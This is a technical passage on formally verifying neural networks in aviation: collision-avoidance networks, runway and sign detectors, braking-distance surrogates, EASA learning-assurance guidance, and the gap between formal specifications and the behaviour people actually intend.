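For the first case, Bak and Tran suggest increasing the system's range so that the turn can start earlier. A rough calculation suggests that the aircraft had enough room anyway. If it had made a strong left turn for 30 seconds and then flown straight, the two aircraft would have stayed more than 5,000 feet apart.

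The likely cause in the fourth case is that the system measures the intruder's direction as an angle between −180° and 180°. When an intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the situation has hardly changed.

Random simulation finds only some of these collisions. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch. In the same-altitude simulations, the aircraft's own speed in a collision never exceeded 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882.

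Developers of collision-avoidance systems often simulate many encounters with and without the system and compare the number of near mid-air collisions. A system can greatly reduce that number and still cause a few collisions that would not have happened without it. The people responsible for safety have to decide whether those collisions are acceptable. Their decision determines whether "no collision in any encounter" is the right closed-loop property or is stricter than intended.

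Bak and Tran did obtain one proof. They restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, used a finer grid, and checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, finding no collisions. The proof covers only the rounded system and checks separation only once a second, while two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can fly through the 500-foot circle in half a second. Bak and Tran note that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

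### Starting from a proof about the flight

Engineers can also start from the flight by proving, in a mathematical model of aircraft motion, that a rule for choosing advisories prevents collisions. They then require the network to obey the rule. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the model is E, the rule is S and the absence of collisions is G. A theorem prover checks that G follows from E and S, and a verifier checks that the network satisfies S.

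Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, found such a rule for the version of ACAS X that tells airline pilots to climb or descend. Their model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. Simplified, the theorem they proved with the theorem prover KeYmaera X has the form

start ∧ safe → [(keep the advisory or choose a safe one; pilot accelerates; aircraft move)*] no collision

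The star means the steps in parentheses can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean the conclusion holds for every possible run. The theorem therefore covers flights of any length and pilots who climb harder than advised.

Most of the work went into the formula for "safe". Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravitational acceleration or more, at least about 8 feet per second squared, until the aircraft reaches that rate. From level flight this takes at most 3.1 seconds, and from then on the height gained t seconds after the acceleration begins is at least 25t − 39 feet.

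A near mid-air collision also requires a vertical separation of 100 feet or less. If the intruder flies level at the same altitude, the aircraft must be more than 100 feet higher by the time the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet. This gives

25t − 39 > 100, so t > 5.6 seconds

At a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than about 6,100 feet away. The general formula applies in the same way to all heights, speeds and advisories.

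Jeannin and colleagues wrote the formula in two forms. One refers to every future moment of the flight, which makes it convenient for proofs. The other is a list of inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly for a given situation. They proved the two forms equivalent, so the safety theorem holds for both. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this as an example of a more general method, in which an engineer rewrites part of a verified model and reuses the existing safety proof instead of starting again.

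### What the rule revealed about the ACAS X tables

Jeannin and colleagues compared their rule with the tables of a development version of ACAS X. Checking all 648 billion situations for which the tables store scores took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. In about 15 billion of them (2.3%), the advisory with the best score broke the rule although another advisory would have satisfied it.

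The ACAS X engineers replied that the rule was too strict. The system is designed to avoid disturbing pilots, so it often starts with a mild advisory such as "do not climb" and strengthens it later if necessary. The mild advisory might lead to a collision if the pilot followed it forever, but the system is not meant to leave it in place that long.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second rule, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still make the flight safe. The number of violations fell to between 32 million and 899 million (at most 0.14% of the situations), depending on the assumptions about delays and accelerations. Some of these violations are not dangerous either, because an advisory can break the rule even when it cannot cause a collision. In another 11 to 14 billion situations, no available advisory satisfied the rule.

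The first rule produced counterexamples that the engineers could object to, which revealed how strict the rule was, but checking property 3 on the always-left network produces no counterexamples.

The comparison assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. It also covered only the situations stored in the tables, but ACAS X interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification.

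### From the rule to the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how to turn a rule of this kind into a property that a verifier can check on a network. (Differential dynamic logic is the notation in which KeYmaera X states and proves theorems about hybrid systems.)

Their running example is a car that approaches another car from behind, with a network choosing its acceleration at regular intervals. With invented numbers, suppose the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the network decides once a second. Full braking stops the gap from closing after

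20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

At this speed, the car is safe as long as the gap is more than 40 metres. Leaving the speed unchanged for a second shrinks the gap by 20 metres, so the network may do this only if the gap is more than 60 metres. Otherwise it must brake, and full braking is always allowed.

The safety proof is by induction. The car starts with enough room to brake, and every choice the rule permits leaves it with enough room at the next decision. It therefore always has enough room, however long the trip lasts.

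The rule mentions only the network's current input and output, so it is an open-loop property like the ten for ACAS Xu. But a theorem connects it to the purpose of the system. Any network with the property keeps the car from hitting the one in front, provided the model is accurate. A network that never changes the speed doesn't have the property, because at a gap of 50 metres it would leave 30 metres after one second, when the car needs 40.

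A network that always brakes as hard as it can satisfies the derived property because it would never hit the car in front, but passengers would find the ride unacceptable. The property covers only the safety goal in the model, so engineers have to state and check separately anything else they want, such as few unnecessary alerts.

These rules contain squared terms, which most verifiers can't handle, and they combine many conditions. Teuber and colleagues built N³V, a tool that approximates the resulting curves with straight lines and divides the problem into pieces for an ordinary verifier. It then checks any suspected counterexample against the exact formula. For one of the aircraft networks below, a straightforward division could have produced 39 trillion pieces, but N³V needed about 19,000.

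In the car example, one network output an unsafe acceleration for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues gave it extra training in the situations where it had failed. N³V then took about two minutes to prove it safe for trips of any length, except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake could take over. Of four other closed-loop tools, only one proved anything about this network. It took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of driving, starting from 0.009% of the situations.

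### What the tool found in collision-avoidance networks

Teuber and colleagues then analyzed VCAS, a set of networks that issue climb and descend advisories and resemble an early version of ACAS X. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advisory determines which network the system uses. For the closed-loop proof, they used the first theorem of Jeannin and colleagues, which has the stricter rule. They considered only intruders in level flight and excluded the "clear of conflict" advisory.

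The tool proved that two of the eight networks, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", always obey the rule. It showed that the other six do not, and listed every region of inputs in which they break it, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network. Fully analyzing each of these six took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours. In one counterexample, the aircraft has an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network reverses it to a descent at the same rate, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

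The two positive results establish safety only until one of those networks issues a different advisory, such as "climb", because the system then switches to a network that the tool refuted. Teuber and colleagues also found unsafe advisories from the first two networks when the intruder is climbing or descending.

The ACAS X engineers considered this rule too strict, so a later advisory might correct some of the violations in the counterexamples. But six seconds leaves little time to reverse a descent, and the paper gives an example of a near mid-air collision for each of the six networks.

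Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. The zeppelin flew for 30,000 time steps in simulation without crashing, yet N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the network's input space. The simulator drew each gust at random, and the sequences of gusts that lead to a crash rarely occurred. The proof covers everything the wind could do within its limits, including those sequences.

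### Using the table as the specification

Other researchers take the lookup table itself as the specification. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combined networks for VCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS, with small tables that store the correct advisory wherever a network gets it wrong. The networks alone reproduced at least 97% of the original tables. With the small tables added, they match the originals at every grid point and use almost a thousand times less memory for HCAS and more than ten times less for VCAS.

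This removes the errors that compression introduces, but any unsafe advisory in the original table remains. Jeannin and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, though they examined a different table. Agreement at the grid points also doesn't establish what the networks do between them. For HCAS, Christensen and colleagues kept the fixed speeds of the original open-source version, 200 feet per second for the aircraft carrying the system, so their result doesn't cover the range of speeds in which Bak and Tran found collisions.

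### What the closed-loop proofs assume

A closed-loop proof moves part of the specification gap into the model of the world. It aims to show that no collisions occur, which is much closer to the intended property than a list of scores, but it depends on the model's assumptions about aircraft, pilots and sensors.

| | Bak and Tran | Jeannin and colleagues | Teuber and colleagues, for VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
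| Intruder | one, flying straight at constant speed | one, with constant horizontal and vertical velocity | one, in level flight at constant speed |
| Sensing | exact, then rounded to a grid in the proof | exact | exact |
| Response to an advisory | immediate | immediate in the first theorem, within a fixed delay in another | immediate |
| Own aircraft | constant speed, turns at exactly the advised rate | constant horizontal velocity, at least a minimum vertical acceleration | same as Jeannin and colleagues |

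*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, and the intruder's pilot may make things worse, for example out of confusion. It proves that, under certain conditions, the other pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision.

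A safety proof still needs limits on the intruder's manoeuvres, such as a maximum vertical acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

### A pilot who takes five seconds

A short delay can make one of these proofs irrelevant to a flight. In the earlier climb advisory example, the intruder is level at the same altitude, 6,500 feet away and closing at 1,000 feet per second. The advisory is safe under the first theorem of Jeannin and colleagues, which requires a little over 6,000 feet, so a network that issues the advisory has the derived property.

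Now suppose the pilot takes five seconds to react, which the ACAS X specification allows for this advisory, and flies level in the meantime. The intruder is then 1,500 feet away, and one second later it is within 500 feet. In that second the aircraft climbs only 4 feet, so there is a near mid-air collision. The theorem is still true and the network still satisfies its property. The specification gap here is the false assumption that the pilot responds immediately.

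Jeannin and colleagues proved another theorem that allows for a delay. It also allows the pilot to accelerate in the wrong direction before complying, typically at up to half the acceleration due to gravity. The minimum safe distance in this example depends heavily on which behaviour the engineer assumes:

| Assumption about the pilot | Distance at which the climb advisory is safe |
|---|---|
| responds immediately | about 6,100 feet |
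| flies level for five seconds, then complies | about 11,100 feet |
| may accelerate downwards for five seconds, then complies | about 45,200 feet |

The last distance exceeds the 7 nautical miles (about 42,500 feet) that Jeannin and colleagues give as the upper limit for a typical encounter. An engineer who allows for this pilot could therefore never count the advisory as safe in such an encounter, at least at this closing speed. Ruling the pilot out would require evidence about how pilots actually respond.

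Under even the most cautious of these assumptions, the pilot eventually complies. None of the three rows covers a pilot who follows air traffic control instead. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

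## Learned components whose intended behaviour has no formal definition

The collision-avoidance networks receive distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "never closer than 500 feet" in quantities the system handles. A network that detects runways in camera images receives only brightness values. It should report a runway when there is one in the image, and not otherwise, but nobody has a formula for which brightness values show a runway.

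### Why nobody can write the formula

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. A formula for "runway" would have to identify every such list of numbers that a camera could record when pointed at a runway, and no others. An engineer might start with a grey shape that narrows towards the top and has a dashed white line down the middle, but this description also fits a straight road and excludes a runway under snow. Each exception needs another clause, which uses words such as "road" and "snow" that have no formula either. If an engineer finished the formula, the aircraft could run it directly and would not need the network.

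Developers use examples in place of a formal definition. For the runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), annotators receive precise instructions and mark the full extent of the visible runway edges in each image. The developers then check a random sample from each batch. The closest thing to a definition of a runway is therefore a set of instructions in ordinary language and a collection of labelled images, and the labels give the right answer only for those images.

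A verifier can still prove some properties of such a network that don't require a definition of a runway, most commonly local robustness.

### Local robustness

Let x be an image and N(x) the class that the network assigns to it. The network is locally robust at x, with distance ε, if

for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε, N(x′) = N(x)

Local robustness has the same form as the ACAS Xu properties, so the same verifiers can handle it. The input region is a small box around one image, and the output region contains all outputs with the same class. If the output is a number instead of a class, it must stay within stated limits. Aviation documents often call this property "stability".

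The definition compares the network's outputs with each other rather than with the correct answer. For example, a classifier might average the brightness of four pixels, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and report a runway if the average is above 0.5. If no pixel changes by more than 0.1, the average can't change by more than 0.1.

| Image | Pixels | Average | Answer | Correct? | Robust at ε = 0.1? |
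|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow-covered field | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 | runway | no | yes, the average stays at 0.75 or more |
| runway at dusk | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.525 | runway | yes | no, the average can fall to 0.425 |

The classifier is wrong about the field, and a verifier can prove that it stays wrong under every small disturbance.

Checking robustness only at images that the network classifies correctly would exclude the field. The proof would then cover a small box around each of those images, but a trivial change to the scene can produce an image outside the box. Suppose a white line of brightness 0.8 runs beside grass of brightness 0.2. If the camera turns by one pixel's width, some pixels along the edge of the line change by 0.6, which is six times the permitted 0.1. The proof for the first image therefore doesn't cover the second, although a person would hardly notice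 the difference.

A larger ε can make the requirement impossible to meet. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image. A network that is robust at ε = 0.5 for both a runway and a forest would have to produce two different outputs for the grey image. So ε has to be smaller than 0.5, but the aircraft's safety assessment doesn't specify how much smaller. An engineer could derive ε for a pressure sensor from the sensor's known error, but no comparable figure exists for everything that can alter a picture of a runway.

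Networks that are accurate on average may still be unstable. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes an Airbus research prototype that predicts stresses in an aircraft's structure from the loads on it, with 216 inputs and 81 outputs. At about 45% of 1,000 test points, a change of up to 5% in the inputs could push an output outside its limits. A search for counterexamples found all of these points, and formal tools were needed only to confirm that the others were stable. When the team changed the training to improve stability, some of the resulting networks were "stable but not accurate", which is possible because stability doesn't depend on the true stresses.

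### Properties in the network's own units

The numbers in a formal property can also fail to reflect what the property is meant to express. The ACAS Xu networks receive the distance ρ, measured in feet, as the scaled value (ρ − 19,791.091) / 60,261. Property 1 applies from 55,947.691 feet, which is an odd safety limit but scales to exactly 0.6. The two speed limits in the same property, 1,145 and 60 feet per second, scale to 0.45 and −0.45. It looks as if someone chose the region in the network's scaled units and converted it to feet afterwards.

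*Vehicle: Bridging the Embedding Gap in the Verification of Neuro-Symbolic Programs* (Daggitt et al., 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the difference between an engineer's description in units such as feet and knots and the constraints a verifier needs on the numbers that enter the network. If somebody translates by hand and divides by 62,061 instead of 60,261, the verifier proves a property of the wrong region of inputs.

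Vehicle is a language in which the engineer writes the property once, in the original units, together with the scaling formula. A compiler translates the property for three kinds of tool. For a training tool, it produces a penalty that grows as the network gets further from satisfying the property. For a verifier such as Marabou, it produces constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. For a theorem prover, it produces a statement that an engineer can use in a proof about the whole system. Daggitt and colleagues used Vehicle to prove that a simple model of a car with a neural controller stays on the road in a crosswind.

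This works because the scaling is a formula. To do the same for a runway detector, an engineer would need a formula that turns the positions of the runway, the camera and the sun into 49,152 brightness values. A simulator can approximate that formula, but the proof then covers simulated images, not real ones.

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2023), Chuqin Geng and colleagues derive specifications from the trained network's own activations. They record which neurons are active when the network processes images of one class, such as handwritten sevens. The neurons that are almost always on or almost always off form a pattern for that class. A verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every input with the "seven" pattern as a seven. The region of inputs that share a pattern can be much larger than a box around a single image. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten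 digits, the verified regions contained 84% of the data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the method extended the distance that could be verified about tenfold.

The other 16% of the digits don't fit the patterns, so the proofs don't apply to them. More importantly for safety, the patterns come from the network under examination. If a runway detector has learned to treat snow-covered fields as runways, such a field may activate the same neurons as a real runway. A proof that this activation pattern always produces the answer "runway" would then hold for the field too, even though the answer is wrong.

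### Runway signs

How much of the intended behaviour engineers can write down depends on the task, as three aviation projects show. The hardest of the three to specify is a hypothetical system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel developed it at the Technical University of Munich and NASA Ames in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. They assigned the simplest version Level D because it only informs the pilot, who can still see the signs. They then checked which DO-178C objectives its neural network could meet.

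Some requirements look like those of ordinary software, such as processing an image within 100 milliseconds and handling at least three signs at once. But the requirement to detect signs refers to an FAA circular for what signs look like, and the operating conditions are described as "normal lighting conditions and with clear visibility". To specify the rest of the intended behaviour, the team treated the training images as part of the high-level requirements, and colleagues reviewed them for accuracy and consistency.

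The numerical requirements show how a gap can arise even where formulas are available:

| Source | Signs covered |
|---|---|
| system requirement | less than 75 m away, up to 20° to either side |
| network requirement | between 10 and 30 pixels high |
| image requirements in a follow-up study | 10 to 16 m away |

If the image is 128 pixels wide and spans 20° to each side, a sign one metre high takes up 2.3 pixels at 75 metres and reaches 10 pixels at about 18 metres. A network could therefore satisfy its requirement and still miss every such sign between 18 and 75 metres, where the system is supposed to work.

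Dmitriev and colleagues say they picked the numbers in the system requirements arbitrarily, so this is not a fault in a real product. But their compliance analysis would not have caught it, because it treats the network's requirements as both the system requirements and the high-level software requirements. The DO-178C objective of comparing the two is therefore met automatically. Rushby suspects that this comparison is the weak point in conventional avionics.

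The accuracy requirement also has a gap, because it doesn't penalise false detections. The network's average precision must be above 95%, but the paper defines average precision as correct detections divided by real signs. Precision normally means correct detections divided by all detections. If the network finds all three signs in an image but also reports two that don't exist, it scores 3/3 = 100% by the paper's formula and 3/5 = 60% by the usual one. In a version of the system that brakes automatically at a "do not enter" sign, each false detection of one could stop the aircraft on a taxiway. The team also tested images without signs, on which the network had to report nothing, so their tests were stricter than the requirement.

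The team generated 500 images with a flight simulator and added 50 frames from real videos. In early tests the network performed worse than expected, mostly because some conditions had too few training images or the boxes marking the signs were in the wrong place. Since the images served as requirements, the tests had revealed incomplete and incorrect requirements. The final network found more than 99% of the signs in the test images, but nothing was proved about it.

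### The remaining life of a bearing

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, worked with Collins Aerospace on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Mechanics use the estimate for maintenance on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) summarises the results, which appeared in April 2023.

No formula gives the remaining life of a bearing from its sensor readings, but engineers know some properties of a good estimate. It should hardly change when a reading is slightly disturbed, and it should not rise as signs of wear increase. Both properties can be written as formulas that compare two outputs of the network. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) turned them into constraints for a verifier in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*.

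The intended properties are global, meaning they should hold for all inputs. To make the proofs feasible, Kirov and colleagues replaced each one with a set of local properties around the points of the test dataset, and left open how good this approximation is. Ladner and colleagues describe the version that Collins contributed to VNN-COMP as having monotonic shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point. If a bearing wears in a way unlike any in the test data, the resulting inputs may fall outside all the regions that the local properties cover.

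Even global proofs of stability and monotonicity would not show that the estimates are correct. Suppose a network correctly predicts the remaining life of every bearing, and someone then adds 200 hours to the constant in its last layer. The differences between outputs stay the same, so the network is as stable and monotonic as before, but it now overestimates every bearing's remaining life by 200 hours, even when the bearing is about to fail. Only a comparison with bearings whose actual lifetimes are known would reveal the error.

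### Braking distance

The third project had a much better specification because a physics model already defined the right answer. Airbus engineers wanted to estimate during an approach how much runway the aircraft would need. Their reference model was too large and slow to run on board, so they trained a small network, called a surrogate, to approximate it (Ducoffe, 2022, *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*).

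An estimate that is too short could lead a crew to land on a runway that they can't stop on, while one that is too long may only make them choose another runway. The team therefore defined safety as

N(x) ≥ f(x) for all landing conditions x

where N is the network and f is the reference model. This is a complete formula for the safety goal, and engineers can evaluate f at any point they choose.

Networks trained in the usual way were accurate but underestimated the distance in more than half of the test cases. The simplest remedy is to add a fixed amount to every output, large enough to eliminate underestimates in a separate set of 181,000 samples. With a training method designed for this correction, the mean squared error rose from about 5 to 94, so the typical error roughly quadrupled. A statistical theorem then limits the probability of an underestimate to 4 × 10⁻⁴. The method would give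 a false guarantee at most once in a billion repetitions.

*A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* defines the probability over a domain of landing conditions, so it depends on which conditions engineers include. Suppose a network underestimates in 1% of a domain. If engineers make the domain ten times larger by adding easy landings on which the network always overestimates, the figure drops to 0.1%, even though the dangerous landings are just as common in operation. Ducoffe warns that the choice of domain matters for this reason, and notes that certification authorities require the domain to be larger than the real operating conditions.

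A proof avoids the probability but needs a fact about the reference model, such as that braking distance never falls as landing speed rises. The distance at 132 knots is then an upper limit for all speeds from 130 to 132. If the reference model gives 1,200 metres at 130 knots and 1,240 metres at 132, a verifier only has to prove that the network's answer is at least 1,240 metres throughout this range. The network must therefore overestimate by at least 40 metres at 130 knots. Smaller speed steps reduce this overestimate but require more proofs.

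In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) trained a network on points chosen in this way for another aircraft function with six inputs. Its typical error was 445.7, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary network without the guarantee. The aircraft would take the action this function controls less often, but only when doing so was safe.

Requiring the network to overestimate the landing distance turned out not to be enough. Suppose the true distances are 1,200 metres on a dry runway and 1,700 metres on a wet one. A network that estimates 1,900 for the dry runway and 1,800 for the wet one overestimates both, but a crew comparing the two would conclude that the aircraft stops sooner on a wet runway. The Airbus team therefore added a second property, that worse conditions must never reduce the estimate. An exact solver checked it in less than ten hours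 on a laptop.

Neither property covers errors in the reference model. In the Warsaw accident, the aircraft rolled about 750 metres after first touchdown before the spoiler condition became true. A model that assumes the spoilers extend at touchdown would give too short a distance for that landing, and so would a network whose output provably exceeds the model's by a few metres.

### What EASA expects in place of a formula

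EASA describes its approach, which it calls learning assurance, in a concept paper on machine learning. It published the second issue in 2024 and states that the paper is not yet definitive guidance. Developers first define the operational design domain, the range of conditions under which the component is meant to work. For a runway detector, this might include the permitted visibility, sun height and runway width. The developers then collect data to represent this domain, train the network, and show that its performance carries over to inputs it has not seen.

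Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the version for learned components, which has an extra down-and-up in the middle and therefore looks like a W:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the component.
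2. They collect and label data that match the requirements.
3. They train the network.
4. They evaluate the trained network on data kept aside for this purpose.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They check that the converted network still has the required properties.
7. They check independently that the data were suitable and that nobody misused them.

Formal methods apply mainly at steps 4 and 6. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) report that European guidance recommends them for managing the learning process and verifying the network that runs on the aircraft. The ForMuLA project used them to assess stability, robustness and some kinds of intended behaviour, such as monotonicity. Cofer calls them an "anticipated" means of compliance, so an applicant may propose them but doesn't have to.

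According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's objectives also include verification against a formal specification. For the braking-distance network, that specification could contain the safety goal itself. For a runway detector, it could contain output limits and robustness requirements around labelled images, but people and statistical methods would still have to assess whether the labels are right and whether there are enough of them.

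The statistical part uses bounds on generalisation, which limit how often the network will be wrong on new inputs. The simplest version applies to a test set of n inputs that nobody used in training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If a network is wrong on 1% of 10,000 test images, and δ is 0.001, the second term is about 1.9%. The true error rate is then at most 2.9%, with 99.9% confidence. Aviation needs a much lower bound. The runway detector mentioned earlier has a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. To support that figure with the same confidence, developers would need about 69,000 independent test approaches with no failures.

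The bound also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as those in operation. Cima and colleagues call checking this assumption an essential prerequisite. If 1% of the test images show snow but the aircraft spends the winter in northern Norway, the bound doesn't apply. An error here means a disagreement with the label, so if the annotators marked taxiways as runways, a network that repeats their mistake has an error rate of zero.

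### Completeness of data instead of requirements

DO-333's completeness objective requires an output for every input condition. Learning assurance has no exact equivalent, because nobody can list the input conditions of a camera. The closest requirement is that the data be complete and representative with respect to the operational design domain.

In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues tried a practical form of this when they redesigned their sign reader for Level C. They wrote requirements for the images and tagged each image with the requirements it satisfied. The images had to cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. A tool could then trace each requirement to its images, and a reviewer could notice if, for example, there were none in fog.

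The list allows 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, more than twice the number of simulated images in the first study. A dataset can therefore contain images for every item on the list but none of fog at dusk in Boston. The list also omits signs partly hidden by snow or by another aircraft, and counting images can't reveal that omission. The completeness test for the smoke detectors had the same weakness, but it did guarantee that every combination in the table had a specified output. Here, two images with identical tags can differ in thousands of pixels, and the label on one doesn't determine the answer for the other.

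The European Union's Horizon Europe programme funded MLEAP, a two-year project for EASA, to find better methods. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and tested methods on images, speech and ACAS Xu data. None of the methods could isolate even some of these factors. They concluded that all the methods give "fuzzy" information and need careful analysis by experts. They also found that some published measures of generalisation are misleading, because they get worse as the network's performance on new data improves.

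Structural coverage can expose a missing requirement in conventional software, but it doesn't do so in a neural network. The network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single image can execute nearly all of it. Cofer notes that tests can easily reach 100% coverage, and that this reveals neither missing requirements nor insufficient data.

Cofer suggests starting with two kinds of application. In the first, a failure has only minor effects, so testing may be enough. In the second, the network has a few numerical inputs with known limits, which allows formal methods or very dense testing to rule out unintended behaviour. Cofer thinks such networks could eventually support even Level A functions. Vision networks for critical functions fit neither description.

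### Rules and standards in late 2026

None of this is binding yet. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements down from level to level. Its rules and the industry's standard for machine learning are at different stages:

| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA's first proposed rules on AI | published 10 November 2025, comments closed in March 2026 |
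| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | extends EASA's guidance to more techniques and more automation | published 3 June 2026, comments closed on 12 August |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | industry standard for developing machine-learning components | draft, target date 31 December 2026 |

The Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the standards to individual areas of aviation. According to EASA (2026), the new issue of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present.

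EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing one standard, which has the European number ED-324 and the American number ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with the end of December as the new target.

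The draft from August 2025 covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change after training. It also goes no higher than Level C, so developers can't use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. It would cover the sign reader that informs the pilot and the one that brakes automatically, but not a version that steers an aircraft without a pilot, which would need Level A or B. The first edition also excludes the Boeing collision-avoidance network because it was trained by reinforcement learning. SAE and EUROCAE plan to cover that technique in a second edition.

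None of these documents contains an equivalent set of FAA rules, though the FAA has researched the subject. Dmitriev and colleagues mention a study with the Swiss company Daedalean in which the FAA assessed the W-shaped process on a landing system that uses a neural network to detect the runway visually.

### Intent as a separate claim

The FAA has also supported a more general alternative to standards such as DO-178C. Instead of a long list of objectives, a developer would argue that the system has three Overarching Properties. Michael Holloway of NASA explains them in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019):

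- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the definition prescribes, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

A proof about code or a network supports correctness. Intent, the claim that there is no specification gap, needs separate evidence. On the A320 at Warsaw, the spoiler logic was correct, but its definition of a landing did not satisfy intent. The ventilation code in the smoke-warning example raises a question of innocuity because no requirement called for it.

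For the braking-distance network, a developer could support correctness with a proof that its estimate is never shorter than the reference model's. To support intent, the developer would use measurements from real landings to show that the reference model is accurate. For the sign reader, the definition includes the training images, so the developer would have to argue that these images, and the conditions they represent, capture what pilots need. The method doesn't make that argument easier, but the developer could no longer substitute a high score on the test images for it.

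*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023), written by General Electric researchers for the FAA, explores an approach based on the Overarching Properties. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies both the Overarching Properties and EASA's concept paper to a machine-learning case study.

Innocuity may be the hardest of the three to show for a network. A reviewer of conventional software can point to the lines that control the ventilation and ask what they are for, but in a network the same weights that recognise a sign may also react to a red advertisement, and removing them would damage both responses. The developer's argument would have to cover how the whole network behaves on inputs outside the definition, such as images from outside the operational design domain.

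## Ways to find a wrong or missing property, and to limit the harm from one

Engineers have several methods for checking whether requirements are correct and complete, and these save the most money when used before anyone writes code. *Requirements Engineering Management Findings Report* (Lempia and Miller, 2009), a study for the FAA, cites figures from the engineering company TRW, where fixing a requirements error cost ten times as much during unit testing as during requirements analysis, and 100 to 200 times as much once the product was in use. In the report's industry survey, most respondents wrote requirements as English text, tables and diagrams, which someone has to translate before a tool can check them.

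A small example from Miller, Whalen and Cofer (2010), in *Software Model Checking Takes Off*, is useful for comparing the methods. A microwave oven has a Start button, a Clear button, a door sensor and a timer. Its safety property is

always (cooking → door closed)

In the first version of the design, two rules applied while the oven was cooking with its door open. One counted down the timer and the other suspended cooking. The countdown had priority, so the oven kept cooking until the time ran out. A model checker found this within seconds. With the priorities swapped, it confirmed that the property held in every reachable state. The mistake here was in the design rather than the property, but the methods below can also find mistakes in the property.

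### Requirements that no controller can meet

Suppose the oven has two requirements:

- Whenever someone presses Start, the oven cooks.
- Whenever the door is open, the oven does not cook.

A consistency check looks for at least one history that satisfies all the formulas. It easily finds one in which nobody presses Start while the door is open.

A realisability check tests whether any controller could meet the requirements for every possible input. Suppose one requirement for an oven says it must cook when someone presses Start, and another forbids cooking with the door open. No controller can meet both if someone presses Start with the door open, and the tool returns those inputs as evidence. The check doesn't need a design. VALU3S's *Formal Requirements Validation* lists it, and warns that verification usually treats the formal properties as "golden" (assumed correct), so a flaw in them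 undermines everything that follows.

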